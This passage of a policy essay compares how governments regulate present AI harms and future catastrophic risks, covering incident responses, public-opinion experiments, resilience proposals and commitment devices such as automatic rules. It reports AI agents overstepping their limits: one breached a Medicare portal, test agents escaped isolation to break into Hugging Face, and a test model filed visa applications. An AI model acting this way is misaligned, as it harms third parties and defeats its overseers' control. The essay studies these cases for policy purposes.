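These dates make the accord easier to check than the commitments that companies gave Biden in 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether the six companies have hired auditors. But a company could hire an auditor on time and then give it nothing useful to do, since the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies also choose their own auditors, which has caused trouble in finance.

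Britain's Manchester Compact, the agreement on human control of AI that Burnham plans to promote through the G20 in 2027, is at an earlier stage. G20 declarations require consensus among members that include the United States and China, and they aren't binding, so even a successful compact would need national laws to give it force.

Britain has no such law, and its AI Security Institute can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and won the election that July. A parliamentary committee was still calling for an AI bill in September 2026. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

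Burnham's party had already promised binding rules on this same danger, so that promise is a closer precedent for his pledge than deepfakes are. More than two years later, the party hadn't delivered the rules. Ministers can reasonably argue that rules in one medium-sized country would do little to restrain American and Chinese developers, but that was equally true when the party made its promise.

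### Responses to the agent incidents

Predictions that AI agents would break into other people's systems came true in two incidents in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, which the company believed it had isolated for a test, broke into Hugging Face. Governments' responses to these incidents can show whether the warnings had prepared them to react quickly.

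The Australian government learned of the June Medicare breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so it couldn't react quickly. The prime minister said that the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tougher rules. Deepfakes spread in public, so this kind of delay hardly arose with them. It will matter for many frontier risks, because the developer may be the only one who knows that anything has happened.

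OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been involved "since the start", and by 6 September he had opened an investigation. A year earlier, he had allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for a binding agreement on security, which included an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement was a precaution, but it did not prevent the break-in.

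Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, just under four months after it disclosed the attack. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, making it a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (see also Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

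SB 53, California's new frontier AI law, may not cover the break-in. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators wrote the reporting duty with a disaster in mind, so developers might not have to report a serious warning sign that hurts nobody.

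The federal government reacted more slowly and with less force. Trump signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In October his task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models, and its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". A different incident, in which a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications, prompted the directive. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

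At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk and started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, one of its vice-chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued after the incidents that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and that governments need mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

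Governments had been warned about such attacks for years, but neither the US nor the Australian government had a system for learning promptly when one occurred. California moved fastest because its attorney general, like Ofcom in the Grok case, could use existing powers. Those powers seem to have mattered more than whether anyone had predicted the danger.

### Present and future harms compared by jurisdiction

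For harms that haven't happened yet, the table measures each jurisdiction's delay from May 2023, when leading scientists and executives publicly warned of a risk of extinction from AI. It compares this with the jurisdiction's delay on one documented harm.

| Jurisdiction | Documented harm and time to first law | Time to first frontier law | Force of the frontier law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
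| US Congress | Sexual deepfakes: 7 years 5 months | None after 3 years 7 months | None |
| California | Chatbots: 2 years 7 months | 2 years 4 months | Fines of up to $1 million |
| New York | Chatbots: 2 years 2 months | 2 years 7 months | None until January 2027 |
| Illinois | Biased hiring tools: 8 years 3 months | 3 years 2 months | None until January 2027 |
| European Union | Automated decisions: 8 years 1 month | 1 year 1 month | Fines of up to 3% of sales or €15 million; power to withdraw a model |
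| Britain | Making sexual deepfakes: 7 years 6 months | None after 3 years 7 months | None |

Counting from May 2023 makes governments look faster than counting from an earlier date would. The mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" might be hard to keep under control, and starting from then would add 58 years to every figure in the third column. But no government could have written useful rules for frontier models before any existed.

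Congress and Britain fit the track-record argument, since both were slow on deepfakes and neither has a frontier law. The California and New York legislatures fit a more hopeful version of it because they acted on chatbots and frontier models at about the same speed. Newsom signed California's chatbot law two weeks after SB 53, the state's frontier law. One would expect this pattern if some legislatures are more capable than others.

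The EU and Illinois are exceptions, since both took more than eight years to legislate on biased decisions but much less time to legislate on frontier models. The EU was partly lucky. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly to deal with present harms from high-risk uses, and after ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules on general-purpose models to the bill. Without that bill, the EU would probably have taken several years longer.

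The argument most clearly fails to predict what the US president will do. The Trump administration did little to restrain Grok, whose images were hurting people every day, and kept using it. Five months later, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw models that hadn't caused any known disaster. The contrast supports Sunstein's view that governments act early on dangers they can blame on an enemy, because the Commerce Department presented Fable as something to keep away from foreigners. A slow failure of control inside an American company would be harder to blame on an enemy.

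Frontier laws may also have come sooner in some places because they cost businesses less. They bind far fewer companies than laws on biased decisions do, and developers had already promised to do much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. The governor in each state had also rejected stricter terms. The ban on CFCs in hairspray was a similarly cheap precaution. Passing such laws early is therefore weak evidence that a government will take an expensive precaution later, such as delaying a model in which a company has invested billions of dollars.

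The withdrawal of Fable was expensive, and the government reversed it after 18 days. The reversal was sensible if Anthropic's new safeguards solved the problem. If the government reversed course because industry complained, it retreated as Colorado's legislators did when they postponed their law on automated decisions.

### Laws without an enforcement record

A legislature can pass a law as promised and the state can still fail to enforce it. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The European Commission has had its powers over frontier models for four months. It gained those powers 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

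Enforcement also requires people who understand the models. In November 2025 Bonta announced that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). The announcement came six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 and less than two months before the law took effect. The companies these specialists will oversee can pay them several times what the state can.

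The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. A developer that expects a court challenge or an override has less reason to spend money on complying, even if the law stays in force.

Laws on frontier AI rely on companies to describe their own risks, as the EU's Digital Services Act did when X left Grok out of its reports. If a company's safety framework omits its model's worst danger, that framework will be just as useless unless an official notices the omission and is willing to confront the company before any harm occurs.

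## Whether work on present harms helps or hinders preparation for future ones

Officials who sue a chatbot company over a teenager's death learn how to obtain and read an AI developer's documents. That experience might later help them notice what a frontier developer has left out of its safety framework. If so, dealing with documented harms builds the staff, law and public trust a government will need for later dangers.

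An older claim is that the two kinds of work compete, and that talk of catastrophe takes effort away from addressing harms people already suffer. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first diverts "valuable resources and legislative attention".

Both claims could be true. Speeches about extinction might take attention away from deepfakes, even while the regulators who would later handle frontier models gained experience by enforcing a deepfake law. Both claims also support dealing with present harms first.

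### Warnings of catastrophe and public concern

In June 2023 the journal Nature told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price asked why people shouldn't care about both. Whether people can care about both is partly a psychological question, which two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ only in subject matter. One group read five items about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation,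 and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that weren't statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

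| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* (Study 2) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* (Study 2) | +0.11* |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would show falls, but only one figure does. That fall, in how much people in Study 2 thought immediate harms would matter, came very close to statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and found a slight rise. Its reported figures imply a true effect between −0.18 and +0.40, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans (half the people in Study 2 were British). In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate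 harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments. Participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas a legislature has a fixed number of days and a regulator a fixed budget. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the long-term discussion doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms.

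*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage in 27 countries and found that existential risks made up a small share of the AI risks reported.

### Money, laws and officials' time

Evidence from 2023, after the spring, mostly suggests that warnings of extinction did not take effort away from present harms. The warnings had suddenly become prominent that spring, so any such effect should have appeared afterwards.

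Funding for groups that work on present harms remained strong. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. The foundation also renewed its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. In weeks with more searches about existential risk, people searched slightly less about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, after adjusting for general interest in AI.

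President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as safety tests for the most capable models. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The clearest sign that future risks were drawing attention away from present harms came from Britain, where the government held an international AI Safety Summit in November. Three of its four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, which was a reasonable division of labour if those bodies did the work.

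*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each premise of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms. It finds the argument largely unsupported, since attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. But ChatGPT increased interest in AI generally in 2023, so spending on present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The grant and search data can't settle this, nor can they detect lobbying of the kind Sarah Myers West suspects, in which companies steer officials towards rules on future systems.

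Britain's AI Security Institute is a more specific test case, because its remit is public. When ministers gave it that name in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", they said it would no longer focus on bias. They also announced a new team there to study criminal uses of AI, including the making of child abuse images. Concern about grave dangers therefore led ministers to drop one documented harm from the institute's work and add another. The institute has an obvious use for the same experts in studying criminal uses and graver dangers, which isn't true of bias in hiring.

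The EU postponed its rules for hiring and lending tools but not those for frontier models. Missing technical standards and complaints from businesses explain the delay, so it need not be a case of displacement, though it might also look like one.

California's legislature passed its chatbot law and SB 53 in the same session, so at least one legislature could deal with present and future harms at once. The Take It Down Act can't have kept Congress from passing a frontier law, because it needed very little of Congress's time.

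### What moves people to act

Politicians respond to an issue when voters care a great deal about it. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want companies to develop AI more carefully, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Campaigners therefore want to know which dangers turn mild agreement into action.

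In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial that measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act after reading about various AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the main results. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act on a harm that was happening now, or that threatened others they felt responsible for.

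The lab had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, since its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, said the research was meant to help AI safety campaigners. But the index only compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean 14% of people were willing to act. Signing a petition at the end of a survey is also much easier than campaigning for years.

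In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that those about extinction performed worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best, though job losses performed only about average in the British trial. The researchers suggest that extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed very low through years of extinction warnings and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine.

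Trippenbach and several of the others work for organisations that want governments to act on catastrophic risks. They hope that anger about jobs and children will create "policy demand" for broader safeguards. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that the environmental movement did something similar by linking traffic pollution to long-term climate change. But burning less petrol reduces both problems, whereas a law against deepfakes does nothing to keep an AI system under human control. Voters who get the deepfake law they wanted may well stop pushing for broader safeguards.

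American campaigns against data centres show how uncertain the connection is. According to the LessWrong essay, local groups stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, mostly because of worries about water, electricity bills and noise. The campaigns may have slowed frontier AI more than any safety law has. But blocking a data centre doesn't give anyone the power to inspect a model, and the developer can build elsewhere.

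People with different worries about AI have at least defended regulation together. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which would have threatened rules on present and future harms alike. In the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*, Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, said a much broader coalition had formed in support of regulation. She said agreeing on what to oppose had been easy, and that the harder question was "What is it that we do want?"

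### Tools that serve both purposes

The argument that present work builds future capacity depends on how many tools are useful for both. The table sorts the main ones.

| Tool | Use against documented harms | Use against future catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Telling regulators how often chatbots fail suicidal users | Revealing break-ins by AI agents that only the developer knows about |
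| Independent audits | Checking hiring tools for bias | Checking that a developer follows its own safety framework |
| Liability | Compensating victims and deterring careless design | Deterring smaller accidents, but not a disaster that would destroy the company anyway |
| Technical staff | Investigating products in use | Testing models before release |
| Power to withdraw a product | Removing an app that endangers children | Removing a model that proves dangerous |
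| Takedown rules and rights to an explanation | Helping people whom an image or a decision has injured | Almost none |
| Limits on training | Almost none | Preventing a company from building a dangerous model |
| Power to stop a training run | Almost none | Halting development when a warning sign appears |

Reporting duties and audits can be used for both present and future harms, but they have to be adapted to each. SB 53's reporting duty, for example, may not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face because nobody was hurt. An auditor who compares a hiring tool's scores for men and women has only some of the skills needed to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. However, Illinois could learn from New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring audits before its own frontier audits begin in 2028.

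Work on liability may carry over best to future harms, because courts reason from earlier cases. In May 2025 a federal judge let the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death proceed and treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about defects in its design. The families later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. But lawyers suing a developer over a rogue agent could still cite the ruling, and they would have no similar ruling to cite if nobody had sued over a chatbot.

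Present harms can also make later disasters more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI already in use can increase the danger from other sources such as nuclear war and pandemics, for example by spreading disinformation or making governments more suspicious of one another's AI programmes. They also describe how hard it is for a state to regulate a company as large as Google or Facebook. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook temporarily restricted Australian news outlets. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, better rules on disinformation would address a known harm and also help guard against catastrophe. They offer this as a hypothesis, though, and don't estimate how much the risk would fall.

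The argument that acting on present harms builds public trust is more speculative. The LessWrong essay reports that 84% of British people worry that their government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. A minister who had acted promptly on deepfakes might find it easier to persuade them that a costly licence for frontier models wasn't a favour to big companies, though nobody seems to have tested this.

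Laws on present harms can also create opposition to laws on future ones. President Trump singled out Colorado's law on automated decisions in his order against state AI laws, and the order also threatens SB 53, even though it binds only a few developers. A state that had regulated only frontier models might have provoked less opposition.

The EU's AI Act is the best example of a bill on present harms that also helped prepare for future ones. The LessWrong essay argues that Britain's Online Safety Act helped in the same way. That act grew out of anger over the suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell, and ministers keep extending it, but it still had a gap when the Grok scandal broke. The essay says its least proven claim is that everyday safeguards overlap with frontier rules.

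### Resilience as a way to do both

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to focus on measures that help against many dangers at once. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic intervention. Because nobody can predict which disasters AI will contribute to, they make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

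Their proposals fall into four groups:

- *General social strength*, such as protecting a free press and fair labour markets.
- *Groundwork for later policy*, such as research funding, transparency rules for developers, and more technical experts in government.
- *Defences that help however AI develops*, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do.
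- *Measures that help if AI is a normal technology*, such as encouraging competition, releasing models openly, and having several regulators instead of one.

People who fear a loss of control could support the first three groups of measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor hope they will. The camps conflict over the fourth, because a company can't recall a model that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they argue that restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave society depending on those companies never making a mistake.

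By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk. They considered alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, only one defence among many. They also want serious reform of public institutions, and they founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to collect evidence on how fast AI is spreading and whether it could soon improve itself. Self-improvement is what worries Burnham, so the two camps are closer than they were.

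An obvious objection to relying on resilience is that people must survive a harm to recover from it. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, and a power company can repair its grid, but nobody can recover from extinction, and an engineered virus might kill millions of people before laboratories could make a vaccine. Some resilience measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would prevent such harm, but they work only if someone has anticipated the route to harm and attackers can't find a way around the barrier. Sunstein's case for accepting burdens early to keep the option of prevention still applies to harms that nobody can undo, and it supports having a power to stop a dangerous project even if officials never use it.

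To find out how much practical measures would help, MIT researchers asked experts about two scenarios for the next five years. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes one in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and one in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The full report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Without new measures, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. With cost-effective efforts, the experts expected less severe harms but still put the chance above 10% for five kinds, including dangerous AI capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks.

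These figures suggest that cheap measures aren't enough, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The experts had to guess, because the events have no precedent, and a society can recover from a $100 billion loss. The experts also judged "pragmatic" efforts in general, which may not include the thorough institutional reform that Kapoor and his colleagues want.

Resilience is also difficult in practice because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, it takes a lot of routine government work. A country that took seven years to pass a deepfake law could be just as slow at that work, so the track-record argument applies most strongly to this approach in the countries that need it most.

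### Present harms first, if time is short

Taken literally, "present harms first" means that a government finishes its work on present harms before it starts on future ones. Suppose a legislature needs two years to put a law on hiring tools into effect and three years for a law on frontier models. If it does the hiring law first, and the experience saves it a year on the second law, the frontier law takes effect after four years. If it had started with frontier models, that law would have taken effect after three. Doing the hiring law first makes the frontier law arrive sooner only if it saves more time than it took, which would be surprising.

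The later law might be better written and better enforced. That could be worth a year's delay if the danger is a decade away, but not if it is three and a half years away, and nobody knows which it is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, which makes waiting look sensible. Someone who thinks AI may soon be able to improve itself has much less reason to wait.

Legislatures seldom have to choose between addressing present harms and preparing for future ones, as California and the EU have shown. The choice matters more in a small agency, where the same ten specialists can't investigate a chatbot and test an unreleased model in the same week. It also matters in Britain, where ministers control most of Parliament's time and have yet to introduce the AI bill that Labour promised. Ministers could put both kinds of rule into one bill, though a broader bill would draw more opponents.

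The time a measure takes to build is a better guide to when to start it than the date of the harm it addresses. Recruiting inspectors and setting up a reporting system take years, and both are useful as soon as they are in place, so a government can start on them now without deciding whether present or future harms deserve priority. It can work on rules for deepfakes and biased decisions at the same time, since those rules mostly need different officials.

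The advice to deal with present harms first does most damage to measures that take a long time to prepare but have no present use, and so no victims to campaign for them. Examples are a lawful power to halt a training run and a reliable way to check that the company has obeyed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no such power ready and stretched an export rule to cover Anthropic's models. A government that puts off this work until it has dealt with present harms may never begin, because AI companies keep releasing products and people keep finding new ways to hurt one another with them.

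## What would make a promise of early action believable

A government can sincerely promise to block dangerous AI models and then find, when one arrives, that blocking it no longer seems worthwhile. Economists call this *time inconsistency*: the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. Companies that expect this will ignore the promise from the start. To be believed, the government has to make backing down difficult or damaging to itself before it is tempted to do so. Such an arrangement is called a *commitment device*.

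### Houses on the flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account of the problem, using the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, though, the government's best option is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. The government could announce that it will never build any, and people who believed this would live elsewhere. But people can predict that the government will protect any houses already there, so they build, and the government then builds the dams and levees. Only a law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

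The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a similar problem with bailouts. People have seen governments bail out flood victims, so they don't believe a promise never to do it again.

Everyone in the flood-plain story is informed and far-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers consider the whole future at every step. But by the time the policymakers decide about the levees, the houses exist, and nothing makes them consider how people's expectations of that decision led them to build there. The algebra for the best plan differs from the algebra for step-by-step decisions by a single term, which is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier choices, multiplied by how much those choices matter. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical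 households, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting interests.

Electing wiser politicians therefore wouldn't solve the problem, although it might remove several of the causes that critics blame for slow deepfake laws. A government's record still matters, because companies use it to guess what the government will do. If they have watched legislators postpone one AI law after another, they will invest as if the next one will be postponed too, and their investment will make that law harder to enforce.

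Governments keep some promises that they are later tempted to break, such as patents. Once a company has invented a drug, the public would gain immediately if anyone could copy it, so a government that decided case by case would never honour a patent. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would take this policy seriously, because it would discourage future inventions. Governments instead fix the length of a patent in advance. But a patent's owner can defend it in court, while the future victims of an AI disaster can't yet defend a promise to protect them.

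### A model that is too costly to block

An example with invented numbers shows how the problem applies to AI. Suppose a government would gain 5 from blocking a dangerous model and lose only 1 if it did so before companies had invested in the model. It therefore announces that it will block the model. Once companies have invested, the loss from blocking rises to 8. Keeping its word would now leave the government 3 worse off, so it won't block the model. Companies know this, so they invest.

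Now suppose that an earlier law blocks the model automatically, and that overriding the law would mean a loss of 4 for the government in embarrassment, lawsuits and legislative time. Leaving the block in place means a loss of only 3, so the government leaves it. Companies can predict this, which gives them a good reason to build something safer instead. If they do, the loss of 8 never occurs.

Overriding the law has to hurt the government more than leaving the block in place, but it doesn't have to be impossible. The longer a government waits, the more companies will have invested, and the more damage a block will do. If blocking the model did 10 units of damage, the government would lose 5 by leaving the block in place and only 4 by overriding the law, so it would override it. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Democracy needs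 a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). A government that blocks its next model will now hurt ordinary shareholders as well as its founders and early backers.

Legislators in Colorado and the EU wrote start dates into their laws on automated decisions, then passed new laws to postpone those dates. Doing so evidently carried little political risk, because the businesses the original laws would have bound were asking for the delay.

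### Rules that take effect by themselves

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. One way to get a quick decision from a slow legislature is to have it decide in advance.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, 2024) calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements apply at once if AI improves quickly, and they relax if progress slows. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can support the same rule, because those who expect little progress also expect the requirements to stay light.

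Thresholds like these address two causes of delay, long procedures and the demand for proof of harm, because legislators decide in advance what evidence will be enough. But someone still has to test whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. They would therefore make developers prove that their plans keep the risks acceptable, as aircraft makers do. A government could still quietly undo such a rule by raising the threshold or accepting weak tests. Until laws are ready, they also want companies to publish "if-then" commitments to take specific precautions if their models show specific dangerous abilities, though a company can rewrite its commitments whenever it likes.

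Another kind of automatic rule applies when officials miss a deadline. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating hazardous waste before companies buried it. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, burying the remaining kinds of untreated waste would become illegal. Companies that might otherwise have tried to stall the standards needed the agency to finish them, and it issued the last batch on the day they were due. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, wants Congress to use the same kind of rule for AI.

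A default of this kind remedies both slow procedure and organised opposition. But Congress can extend the deadline, and may well do so if the default is so severe that nobody wants it to take effect.

What happens by default when a regulator misses a deadline matters a great deal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require the US government's testing centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity. Under this default, a developer benefits when the centre is short of staff, whereas under the hazardous-waste default the same developer would want Congress to fund the centre.

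Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act uses the stricter default. It would add criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Congress could then delay the safeguards without exposing anyone to the danger of self-improving AI. But people who want no such AI at all would have a reason to obstruct the safeguards.

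The simplest automatic rule is a fixed start date. Parliament let ministers choose when Britain's deepfake offence would take effect. If the act had named a date, the offence would have taken effect then unless ministers made a new decision to delay it.

### Agencies that are hard to starve

Inflation is the main example in Kydland and Prescott. In their model, a government can reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people learn to expect the faster rise, so the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. Many governments have since handed control of interest rates to independent central banks, as Britain did in 1997. Parliament could take that power back, but investors would probably react badly, and so far no British government has tried.

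An independent AI regulator could help with two causes of delay, the shortage of experts and the pressure from organised companies. But it would be harder to defend than a central bank, because official statistics show every month whether prices are stable, while an agency that prevented an AI disaster would have no comparable evidence that it had done so.

The US government's AI testing centre is far from independent. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which has renamed it twice, and its tests are voluntary. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the FDA oversees thousands of products and the centre only a few frontier developers. Even so, if each specialist cost $400,000 a year, the centre's whole budget would pay for 25 people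 and leave nothing for the computing power they need.

Kornbluh would give an AI agency its own source of money, as Congress did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its funds from the Federal Reserve. But a government can undo this arrangement. In early 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't take its next payment, and that summer Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. The Supreme Court has also let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, as Kornbluh notes. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into the law, so that a hostile director would have to break it openly.

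### Lawsuits and insurance

If an agency refuses to enforce a rule, others may be able to. American environmental laws let citizens sue to enforce them, and the federal children's online privacy law lets state attorneys general enforce it. Kornbluh suggests both approaches for AI. Rights to sue are most useful when companies have captured the regulator or a president has told it to do nothing, because neither the companies nor the president can easily control 50 attorneys general and every citizen.

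Courts could weaken these rights without any change in the law. A plaintiff in federal court has to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. Someone who lives beside a polluted river usually can, but someone worried about an unreleased model probably can't. Lawsuits are therefore a better commitment device for duties with a deadline, such as publishing a standard or filing a report, than for a general duty to prevent catastrophe.

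Liability works without any official deciding to act early, because the company has to consider what it might owe later. It also works without anyone proving the danger in advance. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, prefers liability to government approval of models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's strict product-liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, require an injured person to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

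Because a catastrophe could bankrupt the company that caused it, some liability laws also require a *financial guarantee*, meaning the company must show in advance that it has enough insurance or money set aside to pay. Insurance also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company. American law has required nuclear plant owners to carry such cover since 1957, but it also limits what they have to pay after an accident, because private insurers wouldn't cover the worst case. No guarantee is large enough for a disaster that kills millions of people. A government can also undo liability by capping it, as this law does, or by rescuing the company afterwards, much as it rescues people who build on a flood plain.

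### The bills of late 2026

Kornbluh surveyed the main American proposals on 30 November 2026. They differ in how much they leave for somebody to decide later, when companies will have invested more:

| Proposal | Main requirement | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | No recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors | Whether a company has broken the ban |
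| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A working off switch for the largest developers' most powerful models | When to use it |
| Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Incident reports, tests before release or wide internal use, and liability for foreseeable injuries | Whether a model meets the standard |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Safeguards that get stricter with each level of hazard | Where each level begins |
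| Expert report for Governor Newsom | Proof that a shutdown works, and continuous audits by state-licensed auditors | Whether to order a shutdown |
| Senator-elect Adam Hamilton | A safety agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Most of the rules |

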